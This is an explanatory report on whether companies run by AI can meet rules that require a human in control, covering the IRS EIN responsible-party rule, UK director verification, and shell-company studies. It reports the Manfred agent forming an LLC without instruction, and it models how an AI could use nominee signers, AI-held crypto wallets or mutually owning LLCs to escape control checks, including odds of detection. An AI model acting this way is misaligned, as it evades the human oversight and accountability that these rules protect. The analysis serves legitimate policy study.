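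Until 2017 a business could name another business as its responsible party. An IRS page from 2012 described the responsible party as an "individual or entity". In December 2017 the IRS changed the instructions to require an individual, according to the National Law Review's *IRS Makes Changes to EIN Application Process* (2018). The IRS (2019) then announced that, from 13 May that year, only people with their own taxpayer numbers could be responsible parties, which would stop companies from using their EINs to obtain more. The agency said the change would improve security and transparency. Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019), a law firm's briefing, says the rule's older purpose was to prevent fraud and reduce "zombie entities" that have no live person for the IRS to contact.

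In Dana's chain of three LLCs, Tidemark could have named Harbour, which managed it, under the old rule, and Harbour could have named Quay. Each must now name a human, though it can be the same human if that person really controls all three.

The ban on nominees is older than the requirement to name an individual. The IRS's *Correcting Business Information Where a Nominee Was Used* says many applicants had listed people who only helped set up the company, which left the agency with incorrect records. According to the IRS's *Updating of Employer Identification Numbers* (2013), the agency wants the real name because officials lose time when they contact the wrong person about a tax matter, and because owners can use nominees to hide assets and income.

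That 2013 regulation requires businesses to keep their details up to date. A company that changes its responsible party has 60 days to tell the IRS, on Form 8822-B. Some commenters objected to the burden, and one argued that it could cost more than $100 million. The Treasury and the IRS replied that the update would take about 15 minutes, because a company "will always know" who its responsible party is. That assumption was reasonable for companies run by people but may not hold for one run by an AI.

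Businesses have not always kept their responsible-party records current. CPA Practice Advisor reported that the IRS planned to write to about 100,000 EIN holders whose records appeared to be out of date.

Whoever signs Form SS-4 declares, under penalties of perjury, that the application is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. The signer must have authority to bind the company, so a nominee can't sign, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. An honest mistake about a hard case is not perjury. Sam would have less of an excuse for listing himself, because he knows he controls nothing.

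### What the IRS checks

The IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in the 2024 fiscal year, about 87% of them through its online system. These figures come from *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Online applicants answer questions and receive a number immediately if their answers pass the system's checks.

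The responsible party must have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the IRS gives to people who need a tax number but can't get a Social Security number. The system checks whether the name and number match and whether a business with the same name in the same state already has an EIN, according to the IRS's *Online CP 575 Notice Issues* (2026), an update to its staff manual. For certain types of entity, it also checks whether the responsible party has died.

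The IRS accepts much of the rest on trust. Under the IRS's *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), staff may not refuse a number solely because the business has not yet registered with a state. Applicants can be any age, though a child must also give a parent's or guardian's Social Security number. Staff can forward a suspicious application to headquarters as a possible lead, but the instructions tell them to write the assigned EIN on it, so the applicant may already have the number.

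None of the published checks tests whether the named person controls the company. If Dana enters Sam's name and Social Security number, the two will match even though Sam only keeps the books. The IRS withholds some of its procedures from the public, so it may catch some of these cases in other ways.

The online system doesn't verify who is applying either. The IRS rates it at Level 1 on a three-level federal scale, so it need not link an applicant to a particular real person. Software that had someone's name and Social Security number could therefore apply as that person, with or without their consent. At Level 2, the applicant would have to provide evidence that the claimed identity exists. TIGTA recommended Level 2, and the IRS agreed to reassess the system each year and raise the level if the assessment supported it.

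If a foreign responsible party has no US taxpayer number and can't get one, the applicant writes "foreign" or "N/A" instead. The IRS's *Form SS-4 Line 7b for Foreign Responsible Party* (2026) tells staff that such a person doesn't need an ITIN, although Nossaman had expected the 2019 change to require getting one first. Such a person can't use the online system, and the telephone service is only for businesses formed abroad, so one with a Delaware LLC has to apply by fax or post. A faxed application usually takes about four business days.

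This exception makes the rule easier to evade, because an invented foreign director would be harder to detect than an invented American one. An American's name must match a number, but the IRS can't make that check for a foreigner who doesn't have one. On the telephone, staff normally confirm a caller's name, number, address and date of birth, but a caller without a number can still receive the EIN if their position in the company entitles them to it. The exception is still useful, because many honest foreign owners need an EIN before they have any other dealings with the IRS.

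### What the auditors found

TIGTA found that applicants used nine Social Security numbers to obtain 10,271 EINs between January 2018 and December 2023, an average of more than 1,100 each. It is hard to believe that nine people were each making the decisions for that many companies, although one person can own a large number of similar ones. TIGTA classed the numbers as potential waste and abuse, and in September 2024 the IRS blocked the nine people from obtaining more EINs.

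The IRS allows each responsible party only one EIN per business day, but this limit would not have prevented the pattern. Those six years had about 1,500 business days, so nine people who applied every business day could have obtained about 13,500 EINs without breaking the rule. An AI with one willing human could collect about 250 a year. The IRS told TIGTA that it planned to raise the limit to ten a day in October 2025, which would have allowed about 2,500 a year, but the limit in its September 2026 manual is still one.

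Some applicants got around that limit. Between December 2020 and December 2023, the online system issued 8,206 EINs to responsible parties who received more than one on the same day. This was a tiny fraction of the total, but the IRS had cited the limit to justify its low identity rating.

The auditors also found more than 126,000 EINs, issued between June 2019 and December 2023, that listed another business's EIN in place of a human responsible party. The online system had stopped accepting such applications in May 2019. The IRS examined a sample and found that its employees had created or changed the records after receiving a form or tax return. Managers blamed conflicting instructions. Another 1,545 EINs went to taxpayers whom IRS records already showed as dead, and the IRS again traced a sample to manual entries by staff.

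The IRS issued more than 30 million EINs over the same years, so these error rates are small, and the samples suggest clerical mistakes more than deception. The errors matter more to someone trying to trace a particular company. If Tidemark's record contained Harbour's EIN, an official would have to look up Harbour before finding a human, just as under the old rule.

There is separate evidence of fraud. TIGTA's investigators said in April 2024 that they had helped prevent $3.5 billion in potential payments to people who had obtained EINs solely to claim pandemic tax credits. An older TIGTA audit linked 8,046 falsely obtained EINs to 14,415 tax returns and more than $50 million in potentially fraudulent refunds. The IRS has known about weaknesses in the application process for years. TIGTA's *Actions Are Needed to Reduce the Risk of Fraudulent Use* (2018) made 18 recommendations, and the IRS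 accepted 15.

These findings concern false identities, repeated applications and bad records. The 2025 audit does not estimate how many EINs belong to companies whose responsible party, like Sam, is a real, living person with no control over the company. That figure would matter most for AI-controlled companies, but it would be much harder to obtain because an auditor would have to find out how each company made its decisions.

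### Who controls a company that an AI runs?

Suppose Tidemark's AI sets the prices, places the orders and pays the suppliers. Dana is the only member, but she hasn't looked at the accounts for a year. Tidemark can't name the AI as its responsible party, so it must either name Dana or conclude that nobody qualifies.

The argument that nobody qualifies relies on the words "effective control" and "as a practical matter". The IRS seems to care about who runs a company, whatever titles people hold, and it bans nominees for the same reason. If the AI decides how to spend every dollar, Dana's control is only theoretical, so Tidemark has no responsible party and can't honestly complete the form. It couldn't use the online system without a human's taxpayer number, and IRS staff would reject a paper application that left out the responsible party's name. On this reading, the rule in effect bans companies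 without human control from getting an EIN, though the IRS wrote it with nominees in mind.

The argument for Dana is that the definition covers someone who ultimately owns the company or controls it, so ownership is enough. It also defines control by what a person's position "enables" them to do. Dana can log in to the bank account, withdraw the money, replace the AI or close the shop, even if she never does. A restaurant owner who leaves everything to a manager for a year is in much the same position, and nobody would expect the restaurant to name the manager instead.

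Dana's case is stronger for most companies. The word "ultimate" suggests that the IRS wants the person who can overrule whoever makes the daily decisions. The agency's reasons for the rule support this reading. It wants to reach someone who can deal with a tax bill, which Dana can do, and to stop owners from hiding behind other people, which Dana would be doing if the company named someone else. But this reading makes the rule much less useful as a check on AI, because Dana can truthfully give her name without supervising anything.

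It is less clear which powers are enough. The definition requires power over the company and over where its funds go, so the power to stop an AI is not enough by itself. The company that hosts Tidemark's AI could shut it down, and Tidemark's bank could freeze the company's account, but neither could choose to spend the money on new stock. The ability to move the money without permission is not enough either, or a thief with Dana's password would be Tidemark's responsible party. The best candidate has both the authority to direct the money and a practical way to do it.

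Dana could own Tidemark without controlling its money if the company keeps that money in cryptocurrency and only the AI has the key to the wallet. She would still have every right to give orders, but she couldn't make a payment if the AI refused. She would meet the ownership part of the definition but not the part about practical control. The IRS would probably rather have her name than no name, but it might find that she couldn't make Tidemark pay its taxes.

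| Tidemark's arrangement | If control means making the decisions | If control means having the authority and ability to direct the money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and Dana decides | Dana | Dana |
| The AI decides, but Dana owns Tidemark and can use its bank account | Nobody | Dana |
| The AI decides and only it can move Tidemark's cryptocurrency; Dana is the owner | Nobody | Doubtful |
| The AI decides, Dana can withdraw the money and Sam signs the forms for a fee | Nobody | Dana, but not Sam |
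| Tidemark and Ebb own each other and follow the AI | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tidemark has 1,000 members and needs 990 votes to overrule the AI | Nobody | Probably nobody |

The IRS rule matters most for Bayern's variants, which are in the last two rows. Like the banking rules, it requires the paired LLCs to name a human, which they could not do truthfully. LoPucki expected an AI to hire a human where the law required one. To name that human truthfully, the AI would have to give them real power over the company's money, which they could then use against it. Avoiding that risk would require the AI or founder to lie, and the checks described above probably wouldn't catch the lie.

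A company can also apply truthfully and lose its responsible party later. In Bayern's original method, Dana would be Tidemark's only member when it applied for an EIN, and would resign afterwards. Tidemark would then have 60 days to report the change, but it would have no new responsible party to name and perhaps no human to file the report. Tidemark would keep its EIN, because the IRS assigns each number permanently.

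Even an accurate name would mainly help the tax authorities. Federal law generally makes tax information confidential, so the photographer whose work Tidemark pirated couldn't simply ask the IRS whom Tidemark had named. The application also doesn't determine who must pay if Tidemark fails to hand over its employees' payroll taxes, because that liability depends on a different test.

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

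In May 2026, an AI agent appeared to have tested the rule. ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on 1 May that its agent Manfred, which was designed to trade cryptocurrency, had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for a company called Aineko LLC.

TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, a summary of a CoinDesk news report, reports that Manfred obtained an EIN, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, as saying that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had previously started and completed the legal formation of its own corporation.

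BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, says that Manfred completed Form SS-4 through the IRS's online portal and received the EIN in seconds. According to the post, Manfred then opened the bank account in the LLC's name and supplied the identification that anti-money-laundering law requires.

If Manfred did use the online portal, the application must have included a person's name and Social Security number or ITIN, even if Manfred entered them. The portal requires one of these numbers for the responsible party and checks it against their name. Software has neither number, and an online applicant can't write "foreign" instead.

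That is compatible with the boldest claim about the episode, from the website Claw Times, that "no human told it what to do next at any step", because a program can complete an application without help and still put a human's name on it. The speed proves little, since every successful online applicant gets a number immediately. The IRS did not have to recognise Manfred as anything, and may not have known that software was applying.

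The published accounts do not establish whom the application named. The IRS would keep the name confidential, so outsiders would probably learn it only if ClawBank disclosed it. Ohio's records might show who signed for Aineko, but that person need not be the one named to the IRS. Claw Times describes Conder as the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio. This connects Conder to the state where Aineko is registered, but it does not show that Conder was the responsible party.

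It is also unclear whether the named person was the right one. If they could withdraw Aineko's money and overrule Manfred, they would qualify on the more convincing reading of the rule, even if they had no part in the application. If they had only lent their taxpayer number and left Manfred in full control of the money, they would be little different from Sam. An investigator would need to know who had access to the bank account and the wallet to tell these cases apart, which the EIN doesn't show.

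A third party, such as an accountant, who applies online for a client must have the client's signed authorisation and keep a signed paper copy of Form SS-4. The IRS accepts only a handwritten signature as authorisation for a third party to receive the EIN. Without authorisation, a third party can still apply, but the IRS posts the EIN to the client instead of displaying it online. If Manfred received the EIN in seconds, the application was presumably in the name of the responsible party or of someone with their signed permission.

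The published rules have no category for software that files an application by itself. The simplest way to apply them is to treat Manfred as a tool, like a tax program, and the human whose details it used as the applicant. That person would be responsible for any false statement they knew about. If Manfred had used someone's details without permission, that person would be a victim of identity theft, and the form would name no one the IRS could hold responsible.

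The rest of the story calls for caution. According to JBizNews, a manifesto published in Manfred's name before the Ohio registration stated that Manfred already had a bank account. An LLC that doesn't yet exist can't hold an account, so either there were two accounts or one of the descriptions is wrong. ClawBank also had a product to promote, and said in the same announcement that other agents using its tools could now launch American companies too.

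The agent's application was subject to the same legal requirement for a human as any other, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the IRS waived it. BlockEden.xyz calls the episode "a category-creating event", and it may well be the first time an agent handled the whole process. It also shows that software can now complete the paperwork with little difficulty.

### Formation services and Andon Market

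Other companies offer much the same service with less emphasis on independence. On 28 May, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that agents using the financial service Meow could form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. "Each agent can run its own LLC," Arvanaghi wrote. But in the same announcement the agent "walks you through" the process, which implies that a human takes part.

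*Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a post by the investment firm Archetype, is more explicit about who is legally in charge. The agent fills in the forms and operates the account, but the account holder is still a human or business that has passed the required identity checks. The customer also limits what the agent can spend, for example to $500 a month on a virtual card.

This arrangement makes the responsible-party question easy to answer. If Dana owns Tidemark, sets the AI's budget and can take the money back, she can truthfully give the IRS her name. The budget limits how much the AI can lose, but Dana may still not know what it is buying. If another business holds the account, the answer depends on who controls that business.

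In their publicity, ClawBank stresses what the human no longer does, while Archetype stresses what the human still has to do. This difference is more about marketing than law, since a company formed through either service needs a human's name to get an EIN. A customer choosing between them would learn more by asking who can freeze the agent's spending and who can withdraw the balance.

The same reasoning applies to Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna. Luna can't legally employ anyone, so if the shop's workers are employees, a human or a company must be their employer. Under the IRS manual, a business that pays wages to even one employee needs an EIN. The EIN application would have had to name a human as either the owner or the responsible party.

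Describing the shop as run by Luna therefore leaves out its legal owner, the party a customer would sue or a landlord would pursue for rent. An employee could find the employer's legal name and EIN on their annual wage statement, but not whom the employer had named to the IRS as its responsible party or whether that person could overrule Luna.

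## Whether anyone checks that the named person is real and in charge

The name Andon Market gave the IRS would help an investigator only if it belonged to a real person who controlled the company. A company can invent a person, use someone's name without their knowledge, or name a real and willing person who controls nothing, such as Sam the bookkeeper. An identity check, which compares a person with their documents, can catch invented and stolen names. To discover that Sam isn't in charge, somebody would have to do a control check, which means finding out who gives the company's orders and who can move its money.

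The identity check still matters for an AI-controlled company because, as LoPucki observed, software could invent a human identity for itself. If a registry compares a new director's face with a passport, an AI needs a living person to cooperate, and that person may later refuse or go to the police. Once the AI has found someone, though, the check is no further obstacle.

### How Britain verifies a director

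Since 18 November 2025, anyone becoming a director of a British company has had to verify their identity. They can do this for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online sign-in service. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country, a British photo driving licence or one of several residence and work permits. UK residents who have none of these may be able to give their bank details and National Insurance number and answer security questions instead.

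The other route is an authorised agent, such as an accountant, solicitor or company-formation firm that an anti-money-laundering body supervises. The agent collects the person's name, date of birth, home address and address history for the past year. Under Companies House's standard for agents, the agent can either use software to read the security features of one photographic document or have a trained person examine two documents. The agent also compares the person's face with the photo. If the check isn't done in person, the agent must still see the face clearly enough to be satisfied that it belongs to a real person.

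The standard also covers "synthetic" identities, which can combine real and invented details. An agent should ask for more documents if the first ones don't confirm where the person has lived, and might look for signs of an ordinary life, such as recent bank transactions. Agents must keep their evidence for seven years, and Companies House can suspend those whose checks are inadequate.

All these steps are for verifying Sam's identity. The agent doesn't have to ask anything about Tidemark, such as what it sells or who chooses its suppliers. A formation firm may learn more when it investigates a client under the anti-money-laundering rules, but Companies House tells agents that those checks are different from identity verification.

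The process is also weaker evidence of consent than of identity. A person who passes receives a personal code and usually never has to verify again. Companies House (2025) requires a statement with that code for every role the person holds. Someone else might have obtained Sam's code from him and used it to name him as a director of Tidemark without his agreement.

Companies House seems aware that people may lend out their real identities. On its verification page, it warns readers not to sell or give away their identity to "people you do not trust" who want to run a company, because criminals could borrow money in their name. The warning doesn't cover Sam's situation, since he may trust Dana completely.

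### Deadlines, penalties and results

Existing directors had a 12-month transition. They had to confirm their identity when the company filed its next annual confirmation statement, due no later than 17 November 2026. People with significant control (PSCs) who weren't directors had a separate 14-day period to do so, starting on the first day of their birth month.

The rules don't yet cover corporate directors, corporate members of LLPs or the officers of companies that are themselves registered as controllers, because Companies House postponed those requirements when the rules began. A foreign company can therefore be a director of a British company without any of its own directors having to verify their identity.

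It is an offence for someone to act as a director without verifying their identity. A company that allows this may also commit an offence, as may a person with significant control (PSC) who misses the verification deadline. Companies House begins with reminders and a formal letter. It can then impose a penalty, prosecute, or refer the case to the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates misconduct by directors. Courts can fine and disqualify directors. The registrar can impose a penalty only if satisfied "beyond reasonable doubt" that an offence was committed (Companies House, 2024), which is the standard criminal courts use.

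The Insolvency Service's first convictions under the identity verification rules brought small fines. In September 2026 a London magistrates' court fined three directors of two companies £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. So British law already punishes a director for failing to watch a fellow director, although here the failure concerned paperwork. His colleague had taken part in board decisions and signed the accounts. She would not have committed this offence if she had verified on time and then signed whatever an AI put in front of her.

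Compliance rose quickly towards the deadline. At the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had confirmed their identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). Companies House wants every company to be in one of those two groups by the end of March 2027.

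The November figure may make the system look slightly better than it is, because it counts requirements linked to the confirmation statement, and PSCs who aren't directors had their own deadlines. Those PSCs include owners who stay off the board and let someone else sign.

The checks have improved the register's accuracy. In the first year, Companies House made more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and found 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control (PSCs). It mentions fines, prosecutions and disqualifications but does not say how many there were, or how many companies were removed from the register. It also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register but has not yet given a start date.

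Britain therefore checks the named person's identity but not whether that person controls the company. When the scheme began, the agency said that verification would help it to "know who is really behind a company", but this is true only if the company has named the right people.

### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

Governments have long relied on company-formation firms to identify their customers. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 experiment by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether the firms did so. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails asked how much it would cost to set up a shell company, meaning one with little or no business of its own, and which identity documents the firm needed.

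The researchers randomly assigned different emails to the firms so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails. Some of the consultants were ordinary customers from low-risk countries. Others worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or had a profile that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money to a firm that would ignore them.

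Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to follow them, but offering to pay a premium made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms replied less often to the customer with the corruption profile than to the ordinary customer, but when they did reply, they were also less likely to ask him for certified documents. They were more concerned about terrorism than about corruption.

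Firms in tax havens asked for identity documents more often than firms in rich countries with stricter reputations. A customer would have had to contact more than 25 offshore firms on average to find one that asked for no documents, but only about 10 in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In *Global Shell Games*, a blog post named after the study, Sharman (2014) reported almost no relationship between a country's official anti-money-laundering rating and what its firms did. American firms mostly ignored the emails. Of the 660 replies from the United States, 274 offered a company without any identification.

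The researchers never bought the companies, so some firms might still have asked for a passport before taking payment. The team sent a further email when a reply didn't mention documents, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. Firms that didn't reply may have been suspicious, busy or uninterested in foreign customers.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 5,400 new approaches from a second round in 2020 and 2021 with the original ones, and found no improvement. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

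| Result of an approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm wanted identification but no certified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

On these figures, about a quarter of the firms that replied in the second round asked for nothing. The researchers used a different and larger pool of firms, and some of the original firms had closed, so the small increase could easily come from the change in sample. The lack of any visible gain after a decade of new rules is harder to explain. In the same paper, the researchers scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions and found that by 2015 even the lowest scorers had stricter rules on paper than most of the best had in 1990.

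The paper reports that places with stricter rules in 2010 tended to have more compliant firms, and it calls the relationship fairly strong. But differences in the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. The 2012 study is more encouraging. In several countries that regulated formation firms, nearly all the firms asked for documents. Making firms responsible for identification can work if somebody supervises them.

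Britain has since moved closer to that model by registering the agents who verify identities and threatening to suspend careless ones. Findley and colleagues mention that the British register once included a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven", an entry the new checks should catch. Both rounds took place before the checks began, so neither shows how well British agents now carry them out.

The experiment tested only whether firms checked the customer's identity. A fully compliant firm asked for a certified copy of the customer's passport, but didn't have to find out whether somebody else was giving the customer instructions. If Sam had been writing on behalf of an AI, a fully compliant firm would have recorded his details correctly and sold him the company.

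### People who direct hundreds of companies

Some of the same firms sell the services of nominee directors, secretaries and shareholders. The 2012 study lists these among the firms' ordinary services, along with virtual offices. A customer may simply want privacy or a local address.

A nominee director can serve so many companies that genuine oversight is impossible. In 2012 an investigation by the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who had served more than 21,500 companies between them, in Britain and abroad, an average of almost 770 each. A director who split a 2,000-hour working year equally among 770 companies would have about two and a half hours for each.

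British law sets no limit on how many directorships one person may hold. Identity verification could at least make it easier to see when someone holds many, as Australia's director numbers do, because one code links all of a person's posts even if companies spell the name differently. The government gave this as one of its reasons for the scheme, and it may be the scheme's most useful feature as a check on AI-controlled companies.

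The published totals don't show how many people hold hundreds of posts. Companies House has verified 12.18 million appointments, and Geary reports its estimate that 6 to 7 million existing directors, PSCs and LLP members had to verify. That is roughly two posts each, the same number held by someone who owns and runs a single small company, as its director and its PSC. The average could still be about two if a few thousand people held hundreds of posts each.

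A long list of directorships isn't proof of anything either. The finance director of a large group may sit on the boards of fifty subsidiaries and know all of them well. A registry that investigated everyone with twenty posts would spend much of its time on such people. Registries would do better to look for companies that share a director but have different owners and unrelated businesses, and then question the director about them.

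In Singapore, under the Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, in force since June 2025, a person may act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered service provider arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper. Companies must tell the registry which of their directors are nominees and who nominated them. The public can see that a director is a nominee, but only government agencies can see who nominated them.

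Singapore lets nominees serve as directors but asks whose instructions they follow, which comes closer to a control check than anything on the British register. The IRS, by contrast, bans nominees from its form. If Sam were a nominee for Dana in Singapore, a customer could learn from the register that he probably wasn't making the decisions.

The Singapore system still relies on people to tell the truth. Like the Nevis definition, it treats a director as a nominee only if a person gives the instructions, so a company whose director takes orders only from software could argue that it has no nominator to report.

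### What remains of the American checks

Delaware LLCs such as Tidemark are exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government, and the exemption became permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. If Tidemark were a British company registered to do business in Delaware, it would have to report Dana if she were French but not if she were American.

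Banks must still ask a company to name its owners and a person who controls it, and must verify their identities, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains. A bank may generally accept the company's answer about who is in control unless it knows something that casts doubt on that answer.

Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners and controller each time the company opened another account. FinCEN now requires this only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

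Suppose Dana runs Tidemark herself when she opens its first account in January, and the bank correctly records her as the controller. In June she hands everything to the AI, and in September Tidemark opens a second account at the same bank. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to ask again who was in control, and Tidemark would have had to answer honestly or lie. Now the bank can rely on the January answer unless something has made it suspicious.

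On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed adding this relief to the permanent rule. The proposal would also specify the information that banks must collect about each beneficial owner and confirm that they may ask for more to reduce risk, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links the changes to immigration status and to how often banks collect the information. Neither topic has much to do with whether the named person runs the company. A bank could ask for more information to find out whether software makes a customer's decisions, but nothing in these descriptions would require it to.

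EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) reports that the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on the proposal. As of December 2026, the duty to name a controlling individual still applies, but banks have fewer fixed occasions to find out that the name is out of date.

Banks may also miss warning signs. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Banks replied, offered an account and properly identified the owners at almost the same rates for both groups. The amount of money on offer also made little difference.

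The researchers suggest that banks follow routines instead of weighing each customer's risk. If so, a bank probably wouldn't notice an unusual pattern of control unless its routine included a question about it. The study tested how banks answer email enquiries, and a bank may check more carefully before it opens an account or once money starts to move. It might notice later, for example, that a company pays suppliers at all hours while its named controller never calls.

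### A hundred companies and their signers

If nobody checks who controls a company, the remaining safeguard is that the signers know something is wrong and might report it. The strength of this safeguard depends on how many signers there are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI needs 100 companies, each with a human director, and that each signer independently has a 10% chance per year of going to the authorities.

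Each signer has a 90% chance of staying silent for a year. The chance that all of them do is 0.9 raised to the number of signers. With five signers, that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of at least one report.

| Signers | Companies per signer | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 41% |
| 20 | 5 | 88% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.997% |

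With 100 signers, the AI would almost certainly face a report within the year. With five, it would have a better-than-even chance of avoiding one that year, but the chance of a report within three years would be 79% if the same five stayed and their willingness to report didn't change.

If an AI has five people sign for its 100 companies instead of 100 people, each signer could expose 20 companies rather than one. If a report exposed only the signer's own companies, the AI would lose an average of ten companies a year however it divided them among signers. Using fewer signers helps the AI mainly if investigators can trace one company to all the others, because any report would then expose every company, and fewer signers make a first report less likely.

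The other drawback is that five names recur on the register, each attached to 20 companies. In Britain, each person's verification code would link their companies. An official who noticed the repetition could question five people and learn about all 100 companies, without waiting for anyone to come forward. But officials may be slow to act. The IRS took years to block the nine people whose Social Security numbers had produced more than 10,000 EINs. If the 100 companies were Delaware LLCs, the five names might not appear on any public register, and the IRS and several banks would each have only part of the information linking the companies.

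The result also depends heavily on the 10% yearly chance that each signer reports. Signers who believe they work for an ordinary absent owner have less to report. If deception cut that chance to 1%, the probability of at least one report in a year would be 63% with 100 signers and 5% with five. But the deception may not last, because Companies House usually sends formal warnings about a PSC to that person's home address, so someone who never agreed to be a PSC could find out from a letter. Directors are less likely to find out this way, since their warnings normally go to the company's address.

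Loyal signers would be a harder problem. They might be well paid, or might believe that the AI runs the companies better than people would. If each had a 0.1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that any of 100 signers would report that year would be only about 10%. The AI could then hire more people at little added risk, and no single name would need to appear often enough to attract attention.

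Signers may not decide independently, either. If one formation firm supplied all 100 and they did whatever it told them, they would behave much like one signer, and the chance of a report could fall towards 10%. A newspaper story or an arrest, on the other hand, could lead many of them to come forward in the same week. A registry could encourage directors to come forward by writing to each one to ask what their company does and who runs it. Sam could repeat an answer the AI had written for him, but he would know he was lying to an official.

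## What the law does to a person who signs but does not decide

If Sam tells an official that he runs Tidemark when he knows he doesn't, an investigator may eventually find out. The consequences for him then depend on the branch of law. British courts have long held that a director breaks a duty by leaving everything to someone else. When the IRS pursues individuals for a company's unpaid payroll taxes, it generally excuses people who had no power over the money. None of the leading cases involved AI, so we can only infer what they mean for Tidemark.

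### Directors who trusted the wrong person

Two duties in Britain's Companies Act matter most here. Section 173 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". *Breach of Directors Duties and Unlawful Preferences under section 239*, a barristers' briefing from 33 Bedford Row, lists this among the duties directors owe. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director can take advice and still meet both duties. If Sam reads the AI's proposal to change suppliers, compares the prices and agrees, he has used his judgment, but he could hardly claim to have done so if he approved forty orders without reading them.

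Section 173 lets directors act in a way the company's constitution authorises, so Dana could try to remove the first duty by adding a clause to Tidemark's articles that requires the board to follow the AI. That might answer a complaint that Sam didn't think for himself, but he would still owe a duty of care and would have to notice if the AI was ruining the company.

*Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry v Griffiths & Ors* (1997), a Court of Appeal decision that lawyers usually call Re Westmid Packing, is the best guide to how far a director may rely on somebody else. Sidney Griffiths controlled Westmid, an industrial packing company in the English Midlands, and treated its money as his own. He lent it to his other businesses and had Westmid guarantee their debts. When Westmid collapsed in 1991, the bad loans and the guarantee came to about £1.5 million.

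Roy Conway and John Wassell had been directors for 13 years, though Griffiths treated them more like employees. They never studied the annual accounts. They signed some pages of the 1985 accounts without asking for the pages that mentioned the guarantee. They argued in their defence that Griffiths, a respected local businessman, had fooled them.

The court accepted that he might have "dazzled, manipulated and deceived" them, but held that they broke their own duties by letting him do so. Directors may delegate and divide the work, but not to the point of "total abrogation of responsibility", and a board must not let one individual dominate it.

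The reasoning in Griffiths extends easily to a company run by an AI. The judges blamed Conway and Wassell for what they had failed to read, and they would have failed in the same way if software had been running the company. Sam's excuse is, if anything, weaker than theirs, because they did real work in the business and had a plausible person to trust.

The punishment was mild, however. The trial judge banned Griffiths from being a director for nine years, and Conway and Wassell for two, the shortest ban the law allowed. Although Conway and Wassell had ignored the accounts for 13 years, he gave them permission to carry on in much the same jobs, running the company that had bought Westmid's business, which they had managed well. The Court of Appeal would have chosen a longer ban but saw no error that entitled it to interfere.

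### Supervising a delegate

Re Barings (No 5), decided in 1998, gives more detail on what supervision involves. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran up losses of about £827 million that destroyed the investment bank Barings, which the Dutch group ING then bought for £1. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, Leeson's business appeared to earn a large part of the group's profits, yet it kept asking London for money, eventually £300 million.

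The judge, Jonathan Parker, held that directors must maintain enough knowledge of the company's business to do their job. They may delegate particular functions and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but delegation "does not absolve a director from the duty to supervise". The supervision required depends on the company and the director's role in it.

Leeson's superiors had let him control both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Nobody independently assessed his unusually high profits or challenged his requests for funds. The judge banned three directors for four, five and six years.

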